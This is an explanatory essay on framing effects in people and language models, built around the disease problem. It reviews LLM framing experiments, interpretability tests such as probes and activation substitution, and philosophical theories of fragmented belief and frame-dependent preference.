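# Testing whether language models represent differently framed options as the same option

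## One option under two descriptions

A framing effect is a change in choice that occurs when the options are reworded but otherwise stay the same. Psychologists have documented such effects in people since the early 1980s, and *Risky choice framing by experience* (Kühberger, 2021) counts hundreds of papers on them. Large language models show them too. When a model accepts an option under one description and rejects it under another, it may have failed to treat the two descriptions as one option, or it may treat them as one and still value that option differently. Researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, but they can investigate further because, unlike a person, a model can be run thousands of times from the same starting point, and they can read and alter the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

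### The disease problem

The standard example is a problem given to university students in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). The United States is preparing for a disease that threatens to kill 600 people and must choose between two programmes. One group of 152 respondents read that under Program A "200 people will be saved", and that Program B had a one-in-three probability of saving all 600 and a two-in-three probability of saving no one. Of this group, 72 percent chose A. A second group of 155 read the same story with the programmes described differently. Under Program C "400 people will die", and Program D had a one-in-three probability that nobody would die and a two-in-three probability that 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C.

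If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so A and C have the same result on the natural reading of "200 people will be saved", though some critics dispute that reading. B and D are also equivalent, since in both everyone lives with probability 1/3 and everyone dies with probability 2/3. The expected number of survivors under the gamble is 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200, the same number who survive under the sure option, but the two differ in risk, so a person can reasonably favour either. The switch from one to the other when only the wording changes still needs explaining.

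No respondent answered both versions. Still, if the two groups were alike, at least 72 − 22 = 50 percent of people like these respondents would choose the sure option under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* defines description invariance as the requirement that "the preference between options should be independent of their description". The paper treats it as one of the two firmest principles beneath expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. (The other is dominance, which says that an option should be chosen if it is better in one circumstance and at least as good in all the rest.) The majority pattern is to prefer A to B and D to C. But C is the same option as A, and D is the same as B, so preferring D to C amounts to preferring B to A. Strict preference is asymmetric,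 meaning that someone who prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006). Someone who shows both preferences has therefore either changed their mind between the questions or violated description invariance.

Tversky and Kahneman's version of the principle applies only to descriptions that the decision maker would, on reflection, regard as descriptions of the same problem. It requires the same choice under each description, even when the decision maker doesn't reflect. In this form, the principle doesn't cover a decision maker who could never work out that the descriptions are equivalent.

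Their explanation of the switch is prospect theory, in which people first code outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, then evaluate them with a function that flattens out in both directions. A square root function with unadjusted probabilities illustrates this. Coded as gains, 200 lives saved are worth √200 ≈ 14.1 and the gamble is worth 1/3 × √600 ≈ 8.2, so the sure option is preferred. Coded as losses, 400 deaths are worth −√400 = −20 and the gamble is worth −2/3 × √600 ≈ −16.3, so the preference switches to the gamble.

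Tversky and Kahneman name two mechanisms that would prevent wording from changing a choice. A chooser could translate every description into one standard form before evaluating it. People do something similar with language, since listeners quickly forget whether a sentence was active or passive, but they do not do it spontaneously with the options they choose between. Alternatively, the chooser could value outcomes in strict proportion to the number of lives, which would make the options equal in both comparisons above. Either mechanism is enough, so consistent choices are weak evidence that a model recognizes two descriptions as the same option. A model that simply counted lives would choose alike under both wordings without representing them as the same option.

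### The same switch in language models

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models an outbreak problem of this kind and three similar ones about money, equipment and forest, each in both wordings. When the models saw only the scenario, they chose the sure option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording, with the four problems pooled. In other runs, the models first read a few cards of further detail, most of which counted against the gamble. In these runs of the outbreak problem, GPT-4.1 chose the sure programme 90 times out of 90 when it was described as saving 200 people, and 66 times out of 90 when it was described as leaving 400 people to die. For GPT-4o-mini the counts were 88 and 40.

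All six models answered without writing out any reasoning first. Models trained to reason at length may behave differently. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on choices between gambles and found that the reasoning models were insensitive to gain and loss framing, while the conversational models were highly sensitive to it. However, a model gets the top score for consistency in that paper if it picks a gamble in the gain version and rejects it in the loss version. That makes sense if the loss version turns winnings into losses of the same size, because the better gamble then becomes the worse one. It would be the wrong measure for one option under two descriptions, where a consistent model picks the same option both times, so the paper's result is probably little evidence about description invariance.

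The immunity of reasoning models does not seem to extend to advice either. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for recommendations in medicine, finance, education and law, describing the same odds as either a chance of success or a chance of not succeeding. The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4 percent of cases overall, and in 32.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues class as a reasoning model. In nearly all of these changes, the model answered yes or no under one wording and "uncertain" under the other. Answers switched between yes and no in 0.63 percent of cases.

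### Equivalence, recognition and value

Three questions are mixed together in results like these.

Whether the two descriptions are equivalent depends on what the words mean and what the options lead to, not on the model. If the descriptions differ in content, it may be sensible to choose differently under each one.

Recognising the equivalence here means treating the two descriptions as presenting one option, either in what the model says or in how it computes its choice. A model may do one without the other. For example, it might correctly answer, when asked, that saving 200 of 600 and losing 400 of 600 are the same, but not use this when it chooses. Philosophers call beliefs that are available for some tasks and not for others fragmented.

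The model might recognise that both descriptions refer to the same option and still favour it under only one of them. This pattern underlies what philosophers call quasi-cyclical preference.

### Belief and preference as roles in choice

Recognizing an option involves belief and valuing it involves preference, and both terms need care when the chooser is a machine. A long tradition in philosophy defines belief and desire together, by how they guide action. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it, along with one's other beliefs, were true. Preference is the comparative form of desire. It ranks one thing above another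 for an agent and, unlike belief, concerns value rather than fact.

Because each definition depends on the other, a single choice can't determine either. Suppose a model rejects Program C. It may want as many survivors as possible, dislike risk, and have wrongly taken C to leave fewer than 200 people alive. Or it may have the number right and give certain deaths a special weight. Both explanations fit the same choice, so to tell them apart, an experimenter has to see how the model behaves across many questions or examine its internals.

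Most theories of belief and desire do not require consciousness, according to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, though they name exceptions. Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief, and hedonic theories tie desire to pleasure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case for machine belief rests mainly on language agents, programs that add a written memory and a planning routine to a language model, but most framing experiments use a bare model with no such memory. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends reserving words like "belief" and "desire" for carefully specified functional roles. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire". Below, "belief" and "preference" refer to states identified by their roles in producing statements and choices, with no assumption that the model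 is conscious.

### How a model arrives at a choice

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, typically dozens of them. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using that token and the ones before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. By a late layer, the hidden state for "saved" can carry information about how many people the sentence concerns and which programme saves them. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the top layer to compute a score for every token it could produce next.

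Hidden states are hard to interpret by eye, so researchers train probes, which are small classifiers or regressions that predict a property from hidden states. To test whether a model's hidden states represent the number of deaths, for example, researchers collect hidden states *h* from several hundred descriptions with known death tolls, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* comes as close as possible to the true number. Then they try the probe on new descriptions. Good predictions mean that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it, since the probe is separate from the model and doesn't affect how it runs.

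The model uses the scores to pick each token at random. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the model produces that token with probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is a setting called temperature. At *T* = 1, the model samples from its own unadjusted probabilities. As *T* approaches 0, it always picks the highest-scoring token. One answer at temperature 1 is only a single sample, so researchers repeat the prompt many times and take the share of runs in which the model picks an option as that option's choice probability.

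Chandramouli and Gernand ran each version of each problem 30 times at temperature 1. If a model is equally likely to choose either option, the share of 30 runs in which it chooses one of them has a standard error of about √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or 9 percentage points. With the 10 runs that Ge and colleagues used, the standard error is 16 points. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the sampling noise but records only the leading answer. A fall from 51 to 49 percent in the probability of choosing an option would then look like a complete reversal, while a fall from 95 to 55 percent would not show up.

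Each run starts from the prompt and the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. Nothing carries over between conversations, although some commercial products add an external memory, which experimenters can avoid by sending each prompt as a new conversation. When a prompt contains "400 people will die", the model's input therefore doesn't include "200 people will be saved" unless the experimenter puts both in the same prompt. Both framings may have been in the training data, since the disease problem is in many textbooks, and Chandramouli and Gernand could not rule out that familiarity affected their outbreak results.

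A model that chooses differently under two wordings may not be contradicting itself. Chalmers argues that a user is best understood as talking to a virtual entity bound to one conversation's memory. If so, a framing experiment that puts each wording in a separate conversation tests two entities, neither of which has said anything inconsistent. But the same weights produce both entities, and the tendency to choose differently belongs to those weights. Similarly, each of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents saw only one version, so no single respondent gave inconsistent answers.

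### What the tests observe

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for belief and desire in internal representations and dispositions to act. Tests of whether a model treats two descriptions as one option examine the same two things, and they fall into four kinds.

| Kind of test | What the experimenter does | What the test observes |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence check | Asks directly whether two descriptions present the same option | The model's statements |
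| Rewording, reordering and relabelling | Changes the words, order or labels of the options and samples again | Choices, as probabilities |
| Comparison of representations | Records hidden states under both descriptions and compares them, often with probes | Internal states |
| Intervention | Alters a hidden state, for example by activation substitution, which puts in the state from a run with the other description | The effect of that change on the choice |

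## Two explanations: not recognising the option, or valuing it differently

A chooser may know that if 400 of 600 people die, 200 live, and still reverse its choice when the wording changes. If we explain the reversal by the chooser's beliefs, we have to say how it can know this fact and fail to use it. We can instead explain the reversal by its preferences, accepting that it uses the fact and looking for the cause in what it cares about.

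### Beliefs that are available only for some purposes

Most formal models of belief give a person a single credence function, which assigns a probability to every proposition, or a single set of possible worlds, which are the ways things could be given what the person believes. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan points out that beliefs in such models are "always on", because whatever information explains one action has to explain everything else the person does at that time. In one of his examples, Lucille says she doesn't know when asked for the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when asked whether it was Gretl, she says yes, of course. A single credence can't explain both answers, because her credence that the name is Gretl would have to be low for the first answer and high for the second.

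In another of Egan's cases, the power fails during a thunderstorm and someone's television goes dark, so they go upstairs to check their email on the computer instead. When the computer doesn't start, they slap their forehead. They knew that computers need electricity and would have said so if asked. Egan distinguishes this from ignorance because the person had the information but didn't use it when deciding what to do. A framing reversal could happen the same way, if a chooser who reads that 400 people will die decides without using the fact that 200 will live.

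### One mind with several credence functions

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, build a decision theory on this idea. Standard Bayesian decision theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and they use an example to show why this is a problem. Watson has seconds to solve a hard logic problem before a bomb goes off, and the answer is on a note within reach. Looking at the note is clearly reasonable, but under the standard theory he is already certain of the solution, so looking takes a little effort and gains him nothing.

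One remedy is to attach credences to sentences and allow equivalent sentences to have different ones. Framing effects then arise easily. Elga and Rayo give the example of a pianist who can press a key with the ring finger of the left hand. "Second finger from the left" and "fourth finger from the right" describe the same option, but the two sentences can have different expected values, so the theorist has to decide which sentence to use.

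The remedy also allows too much, since it lets a person be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. The theorist cannot solve this by requiring credences to respect only the obvious entailments. If *A*₁ obviously entails *A*₂, *A*₂ obviously entails *A*₃, and so on, then a credence function *q* that respects each step has *q*(*A*₁) ≤ *q*(*A*₂) ≤ … ≤ *q*(*A*ₙ). So *q* also respects the entailment from *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, even if mathematicians took centuries to find it.

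Elga and Rayo's solution is to give one mind a family of credence functions, arranged in an access table. Each row has a choice condition *c*, which is a type of situation in which the person acts, and a probability function *P*_c, which represents the information the person can use in that situation. Each *P*_c is coherent, but different rows may assign different probabilities to the same claim. Their example is a crossword entry with four blanks followed by the letters M and T. A solver who knows the word "dreamt" and uses it in essays may still fail to think of it. The solver gives a high probability to "dreamt" being an English word with that spelling in the row for working on the puzzle with the word in mind, and a low probability in the row for working on it without the word in mind.

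Their Fragmented Choice Rule is that a person in condition *c* should maximize expected utility relative to *P*_c. In a simple version, the expected utility of an option *x* is

EU_c(*x*) = Σ *P*_c(*o* given *x*) × *u*(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o* and *u*(*o*) is how much the person values each of them. For someone whose table has only one row, this is the ordinary rule.

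The disease problem shows how the rule can produce a framing reversal. Suppose a chooser values *n* survivors at √*n* under both wordings, so that its values never change. Under "200 people will be saved", it is certain that the sure programme leaves 200 alive. Under "400 people will die", it doesn't have the subtraction to hand, and gives a probability of 1/2 to 200 survivors and 1/2 to none. It understands the gamble correctly both times. (The probability of 1/2 is invented for the example.)

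| Choice condition | Probability that the sure programme leaves 200 alive | Value of the sure programme | Value of the gamble | What the chooser does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing, with "200 people will be saved" | 1 | 14.1 | 8.2 | Takes the sure programme |
| Choosing, with "400 people will die" | 1/2 | 7.1 | 8.2 | Takes the gamble |
| Answering "How many live if 400 of 600 die?" | 1 | – | – | Answers "200" |

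The chooser maximizes expected utility both times, and its choice reverses only because it can use different information. Each *P*_c assigns probabilities to sets of possible worlds, and 600 minus 400 is 200 in every possible world, so the chooser can't be unsure of the arithmetic. Its uncertainty in the middle row must be about language, namely whether "400 people will die" truly describes an outcome in which 200 live.

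The theory also offers a reason why the chooser doesn't do the subtraction. Elga and Rayo treat attending to a new sentence as one more option with an expected utility. A chooser who expects to gain little from thinking further will decide straight away.

Elga and Rayo warn against inferring a person's beliefs from a single row of the table. The crossword solver has a row with a low probability for "dreamt" being a word, but doesn't believe that it isn't one. They propose ascribing a set of beliefs and desires to someone when they predict roughly the same behaviour as the whole table does. By that standard, a framing reversal alone doesn't show that the chooser above lacks the belief that 200 people survive when 400 die. It may well have that belief, if it can use the fact in enough other situations.

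They also mention that a fuller version of the theory could put a value function *V*_c beside *P*_c in each row. The same reversal could then occur with no difference in information. Suppose the chooser is certain of 200 survivors under both wordings, but codes outcomes as losses under the loss wording, as in prospect theory. The sure programme (−20) then ranks below the gamble (−16.3), so the chooser takes the gamble, as before. An access table that fits the choices is therefore no evidence that the chooser's mind is divided in its beliefs rather than its values.

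### Whether fragments explain anything

Philosophers have raised both psychological and logical objections to fragmentation. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, discusses Magellan, who believes that Apple Street runs north–south, that Banana Street runs east–west, and that the two streets are parallel. He has never brought all three beliefs to mind at once. Some of the directions he gives fit his beliefs about which way each street runs, and others fit his belief that they are parallel. A defender of fragmentation puts the conflicting beliefs in separate fragments, which guide Magellan on different occasions.

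Norby doubts that these fragments correspond to anything in psychology. Whether a memory comes to mind depends on how recently and how often the person has recalled it, and on cues in the surroundings. These factors vary between memories within a single memory system. A picture of an octopus can bring back facts about octopuses but not facts about spiders, even though the same system stores both. Fragments would therefore have to cut across the divisions between memory systems that psychologists have found.

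Norby argues that fragments explain nothing if they are only a modelling device. The obvious law would be that someone who believes *p* is disposed to act as if *p* is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. But a fragment being active just means that it guides what the person does, so the law means only that people are disposed to act as if *p* is true when they are disposed to act as if *p* is true. A weaker law, that believers in *p* act as if *p* is true in some circumstances, also fits people who don't believe *p*. For example, if someone says that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat, a listener who knows the tooth isn't gold may talk as if it were, to keep the conversation going.

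Elga and Rayo take no position on whether fragments match any module of the mind, which deals with the worry about memory systems. The charge of triviality is harder to answer. In the table above, the only reason for writing 1/2 in the middle row was the choice that the row was meant to explain. The row would have explanatory value if it also predicted something else, such as the chooser giving a low estimate of survivors, or refusing to bet that there would be 200, while still working from the loss wording.

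The logical objection concerns omniscience, the idealisation that agents believe all the logical consequences of their beliefs. Fragmentation is supposed to remove this idealisation by placing premises in different fragments, so that the person never combines them. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that the problem comes back inside each fragment. If a fragment is a set of possible worlds, and certain premises and rules of inference hold in all of them, then everything derivable from those premises by those rules also holds in all of them. So a person who believes two premises and a couple of simple rules in one fragment also believes every conclusion that follows from them, however long the derivation.

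Bjerring and Tang consider two replies a defender could make. The first is that even a handful of premises and rules could be scattered across fragments. But then nothing ensures that people make the most trivial inferences, and Elga and Rayo wanted a theory of logically competent agents. The second is that people could know a rule in general without seeing that a particular case falls under it, which is hard to believe of someone who understands the sentences involved. Elga and Rayo can also appeal to salience, since they require a person to respect an entailment only when the sentences in it are salient, or at the front of the person's attention. Bjerring and Tang reply that if the premises and the rule are salient, it is unclear why a conclusion one easy step away would not be.

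For this reason, the disease problem is an awkward case for fragmentation, since the inference is a single subtraction. In Lucille's case and the crossword, the person failed to retrieve information stored in memory, but here the chooser has just read that 600 lives are at risk and that 400 people will die. Anyone who explains the reversal by fragmentation has to say which of these facts, or what knowledge of subtraction, becomes unavailable when the chooser decides, or else why the chooser never attends to the number 200. Bjerring and Tang's argument is about a formal model, though, so it doesn't count against the psychological claim that people often skip an easy step.

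### What a belief is about

Physicians tend to believe that some lung cancer patients should have surgery with a 90 percent one-month survival rate, and tend not to believe that they should have surgery with 10 percent mortality in the first month. The physicians have both concepts, both phrases are easy to parse, and the arithmetic is trivial. *The Logic of Framing Effects* (Berto and Özgün, 2023) attributes the difference to subject matter, because talk of mortality makes people think about death and talk of survival need not.

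They combine this with a distinction from cognitive psychology. Working memory holds a few items for a short time while a person thinks with them, and long-term memory holds everything else the person has stored. A belief is active if it is in working memory and passive if it is only in long-term memory.

In their logic, the mind consists of memory cells. Each cell has some information, which is a set of possible worlds *O*, and a topic *a*. A person who has that cell in working memory actively believes a sentence φ when two conditions hold:

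- φ is true in every world in *O*;
- the topic of φ is part of *a*.

Passive belief has the same two conditions, applied to the combined information and combined topic of all the cells.

"The survival rate is 90 percent" and "the mortality rate is 10 percent" are true in exactly the same worlds, so any cell that meets the first condition for one sentence meets it for the other. But a cell whose topic is survival alone fails the second condition for the sentence about mortality. The physician then actively believes one sentence and not the other. Berto and Özgün show that this can happen even if the physician passively believes the two sentences are equivalent. In the terms used here, a chooser can have the equivalence in storage and still not recognize it when choosing.

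This version has an advantage over the access table because it doesn't assume any doubt about what words mean. But it does require survival and death to be separate topics. Berto and Özgün hold that negation adds no topic, so "John isn't handsome" is about the same thing as "John is handsome". If "survive" meant only "not die", the two sentences about surgery would share a topic and the framing effect would disappear from the model.

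The disease problem raises a further difficulty. Both versions begin with a disease expected to kill 600 people, so a chooser who then reads that 200 will be saved seems to have death in mind already. The logic also has no utilities, so a difference in active belief leads to a difference in choice only with an extra assumption.

### One programme and two conflicting principles

A chooser can also reverse their choice without misjudging or forgetting any fact about the options. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, model a decision as a series of judgements on propositions. The last proposition, the target, is usually a ranking such as "*x* is strictly preferred to *y*". Before reaching it, the person considers some facts and general principles. For each proposition, the person has an initial disposition, the judgement they would make if they considered it in isolation. They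 take the propositions in some order, which Gold and List call a decision path. If the propositions accepted so far settle the next one, the person follows the logic, even against their disposition. Otherwise they follow their disposition.

In the disease problem, Gold and List treat A and C as a single programme from the start, and B and D likewise. Their chooser is disposed to accept four facts. The sure programme certainly saves some people, and the gamble risks saving no one. The sure programme certainly lets some people die, and the gamble offers a chance that no one will. The chooser is also disposed to accept two principles:

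- a programme that saves some lives for certain is better than one that risks saving no one;
- a programme that offers a chance of no deaths is better than one that consigns some people to death for certain.

When the options are described in terms of lives saved, the chooser may consider the facts about saving, apply the principle about saving, and choose the sure programme. When they are described in terms of deaths, the chooser may instead consider the facts about deaths, apply the principle about deaths, and choose the gamble. The chooser stops once they have ranked the options and never considers the remaining facts and principles.

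List proved that the order in which a person considers propositions can change their decision on a target proposition exactly when their initial dispositions are implicitly inconsistent. This means that one consistent set of propositions the person is disposed to accept entails the target and another entails its negation. A framing effect also requires that the two wordings actually lead the person to consider propositions in orders that produce different decisions, and Gold and List say that psychologists would have to find out when this happens.

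Whether to call this a belief explanation is partly a matter of labels. The chooser has failed to reason something through, because it hasn't noticed that its principles conflict when applied to this pair of programmes. But those principles are about which outcomes are better, and its factual beliefs are all correct. So a chooser can fully recognise that the two options are equivalent and still reverse its choice when the framing changes, because it has never had to reconcile its values.

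### Agamemnon

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a framing effect can survive even when the chooser clearly sees the conflict between their preferences. His main example comes from Aeschylus. Agamemnon's fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same outcome.

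If *o* is Iphigenia's death, *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the two ways of framing it, and *A* is failing the ships and people, Agamemnon's preferences are

*F*₁(*o*) ≻ *A* ≻ *F*₂(*o*),

where ≻ means "is preferred to". Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. They would form a real cycle if *F*₁(*o*) and *F*₂(*o*) counted as the same object of preference, since Agamemnon would then prefer *o* to *A* and *A* to *o*. Bermúdez denies that they do. In his view people have preferences over outcomes as framed, and each frame brings out reasons that are hard to see from within the other. Ivanković (2022), in a review of *Frame It Again*, Bermúdez's book on the subject, reports his further claim that an Agamemnon who used only one of the frames would be less rational, because he would miss something important about his situation.

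Only the preference explanation applies here, since Agamemnon is not mistaken about what he would be doing. Critics have mostly disputed whether his attitudes count as preferences in the relevant sense.

Lau argues in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle* that Agamemnon's preferences hold only other things being equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea can choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee without inconsistency. Similarly, Agamemnon can prefer, other things being equal, failing his people to murdering his daughter, and still judge that in this case he should kill her. Once he has taken everything into account, he ranks killing her in the same place however he describes it.

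Weisel and Zultan (2022) make a related diagnosis in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*. They think Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. In their view, Agamemnon faces an ordinary trade-off between a good aspect of the killing, that it obeys a goddess, and a terrible one, that it is the murder of a child.

Ivanković has a similar doubt, based on the money pump. Someone who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap, and can keep trading around the cycle until they have no money left. Bermúdez's characters don't trade this way. Most are stuck in indecision, and Ivanković asks whether they have only "quasi-preferences", considerations that bear on a decision they have yet to make.

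These replies work well when a chooser sees both descriptions and must settle on one action, but less well for the disease problem, where a chooser acts on one description and, in a separate trial, sees the other and does the opposite. That chooser has made two opposite decisions, not just weighed two considerations in one undecided case. The replies cover this only if we add that the wording changes how much each aspect counts. Weisel and Zultan allow for something like this, since they accept that framing can affect behaviour by changing how people perceive particular aspects of an outcome.

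Lau also argues that a frame can be part of what a person chooses. Some projects may succeed only if the person takes them on with a certain mindset, such as seeing stress as useful. The option is then the project together with a commitment to the mindset, and ranking this above the project alone does not violate description invariance. The argument has to be limited to cases like this one, where the mindset changes what happens and the two options therefore have different consequences. If any difference in wording made a new option, nobody could ever violate description invariance.

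A third criticism concerns the claim that people have preferences only over framed outcomes. *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022) points out that Bermúdez's characters know that both frames describe the same underlying outcome. So they can think of the outcome without either frame, and Bermúdez needs to explain why they can't also have a preference about it when they think of it that way. The criticism doesn't show that they do have such a preference. Agamemnon might understand that both frames describe the same death and still have no settled attitude to it apart from the frames.

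Bermúdez is much stricter about laboratory cases. According to Ivanković, Bermúdez holds that people are irrational if they don't adjust their preferences after someone points out that the survival figures are the same under both wordings of the disease problem. He defends keeping the differing preferences only in cases like Agamemnon's, where the frames bring out different reasons. His argument therefore doesn't excuse a chooser who keeps reversing between 200 saved and 400 dead, but such a chooser could still be in the state it describes, whether or not that state is rational.

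### What happens when the chooser learns of the equivalence

The two explanations are easiest to tell apart when someone shows the chooser that the descriptions are equivalent. Elga and Rayo model this with a rule called Fragmented Inference. When a person enters a new choice condition, every *P*_c in the table updates on the logical information that is obvious in that condition. In their example, Watson can buy a bet for £5 that pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction. Watson attends to its parts one at a time, adding a little information at each step, until the sentence has a probability of 0 in every row and he declines the bet.

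Suppose the chooser in the disease problem learns that "400 people will die" describes an outcome with 200 survivors. The probability in the middle row rises from 1/2 to 1, and the value of the sure programme rises from 7.1 to 14.1. This is more than the gamble's 8.2, so the reversal disappears. If the difference was instead in the value function, the same information changes nothing, because the chooser was already certain of the number of survivors.

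| Source of the reversal | Sure programme under loss wording, before | Sure programme under loss wording, after | Gamble | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information differs between wordings | 7.1 | 14.1 | 8.2 | Sure programme |
| Values differ between wordings | −20 | −20 | −16.3 | Gamble |

The belief explanation also predicts which option the chooser will settle on. A chooser who values *n* survivors at √*n* is risk-averse and should settle on the sure programme under both wordings. One who values them at *n*² should settle on the gamble, which is worth 1/3 × 600² = 120,000 to it, compared with 200² = 40,000 for the sure programme. So if researchers measure the chooser's attitude to risk separately, they can predict which of its two earlier choices it will give up.

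Elga and Rayo call their rule a toy model. It assumes perfect memory, and they expect that some rows would not update in a more general version. A language model that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones could benefit from learning of the equivalence only until that conversation ends.

In Berto and Özgün's logic, a person can passively believe that two options are equivalent and still be affected by framing. Having both topics in working memory helps. By one of their axioms, if φ necessarily implies ψ, and a person actively believes φ and has the topic of ψ in working memory, then the person actively believes ψ. A reminder at the moment of choice should therefore remove the framing effect, but a lesson learned long before may not.

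In Gold and List's model, the chooser already treats the two descriptions as one programme, so it learns nothing new from being told only that they are equivalent. Seeing the second description does matter, because it leads the chooser to consider the other principle. If the chooser has already worked through the wording about saving and ranked the sure programme first, then when it considers the facts about deaths, what it has already accepted entails that the principle about deaths is false, so it rejects that principle. Its choices become consistent, following whichever wording came first. Gold and List mention another possible rule, under which the chooser keeps the new judgement and revises the old ones, so its choices would follow the last wording instead.

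If the chooser is like Agamemnon, the reversal should remain. He knows from the start that the two descriptions are equivalent, so hearing it again gives him no reason to change how he ranks them.

None of these predictions is certain to hold. A chooser whose values shift with the wording may still give matching answers to avoid seeming inconsistent. Tversky and Kahneman, quoted by Gold and List, say that people wish their preferences did not depend on the frame, but are often unsure how to resolve an inconsistency once they find it. Such a chooser could settle on either option, whatever its attitude to risk. A reversal that persists may still come from belief, if the chooser accepts that the options are equivalent when told so, but then decides without using that fact, like the person who went upstairs to turn on the computer.

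## Checking that two descriptions really are equivalent

A model can recognize that two descriptions present the same option only if they actually do. If the descriptions differ in content, a model that chooses differently under each one may be reading them correctly, but a test of recognition would score this as a failure. The test would also score a model as correct for calling the descriptions the same when they aren't.

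### Three kinds of equivalence

Two sentences are logically equivalent if each entails the other. In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie give the example of describing a treatment as having either a 20 percent mortality rate within five years or an 80 percent survival rate after five years. Each description follows from the other without any background assumptions.

In the disease problem, the sure programme is described as either "200 people will be saved" or "400 people will die". These are the same outcome only if 600 lives are at risk, everyone at risk is either saved or dies, and the numbers are exact. In a town of 1,000 people, 200 could be saved and 400 could die while the rest never fall ill, so the reader needs to know how many people are at risk. The philosopher Sarah Fisher points out on a research poster that a person can also survive without being saved. To rule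 this out, the reader must assume that all 600 would die without a programme and that the programmes are the only way to be saved. Given all these assumptions, the descriptions have the same stated consequences.

Even when two descriptions state the same facts, the wording may tell the reader something more, because someone chose it. Sher and McKenzie call two descriptions information equivalent if a speaker's choice between them supports no inference that matters for the decision. They argue that description invariance should apply only to such descriptions.

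Claus's *Framing effects as a semantic puzzle* sorts explanations of framing effects by whether the two descriptions differ in their truth conditions, in what they imply, or only in how people represent them.

### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

Number words often give a minimum. Someone who says they have $200 for a flight may well have more. *Rationalising Framing Effects* (Fisher, 2020) considers what happens if people read the disease problem this way. If at least 200 people are saved, between 200 and 600 could survive, but if at least 400 die, between 0 and 200 could survive. The sure programme is then better under the gain wording than under the loss wording, so it makes sense to choose it in the first case and reject it in the second.

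In 2014, the psychologist David Mandel tested whether the framing effect depends on how people read the number in the sure option by adding "exactly" or "at least" to it. Fisher reports that Mandel found no significant framing effect with "exactly" and a large one with "at least". In another of Mandel's experiments, people said how they had read the number after choosing, and only those who had read it as a minimum showed the standard effect.

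The evidence that "exactly" removes the framing effect is weaker than it sounds. According to figures in *Exactly* (Simmons and Nelson, 2013), the gap between the two wordings fell from 32 percentage points to 16 when the word was added. With about 38 people per group, the standard error of the smaller gap is √(0.59 × 0.41/38 + 0.43 × 0.57/38), or about 11 points, so the experiment couldn't show whether the effect had vanished or stayed the same. Simmons and Nelson repeated it with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects* (Claus and Walch, 2024) also reports an effect with the German word for "exactly", among 52 students who answered both versions with other tasks in between.

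Claus and Walch then compared "at most" with "up to". Both phrases set the same maximum, and saving at most 200 people is a worse prospect than losing at most 400. If people cared only about how many might survive, either phrase should reverse the framing effect. "At most" did reverse it, but with "up to" the effect kept its usual direction.

People's reports of how they read the numbers may depend on when researchers ask. In Mandel's experiment, 64 percent said they read them as minimums, but the question came straight after the choice, so some may have been justifying what they had just chosen. When Claus put other tasks between the choice and the question, 79 percent said they read the numbers as exact, and these people still showed a framing effect.

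Stating both halves of the outcome also removes the ambiguity. If at least 200 of the 600 are saved and at least 400 are not, then exactly 200 are saved. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* notes that in the standard problem, the sure option states only half of its outcome, while the gamble states both halves.

In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) gave 1,697 US adults four problems of this type, about people, crops, money and animals. Some participants read the usual incomplete descriptions. Others read complete ones, such as "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved" or "200 people do not die and 400 people die". With complete descriptions, the framing effect was less than half as large but still present. Earlier studies had typically found no effect with complete descriptions, but DeKay notes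 that most of those studies were small.

| Experiment | Wording of the sure option | Chose it under gain wording | Chose it under loss wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel's second experiment | Standard | 58% | 26% | 32 |
| Mandel's second experiment | "Exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 |
| University classes, reported by Simmons and Nelson | "Exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 |
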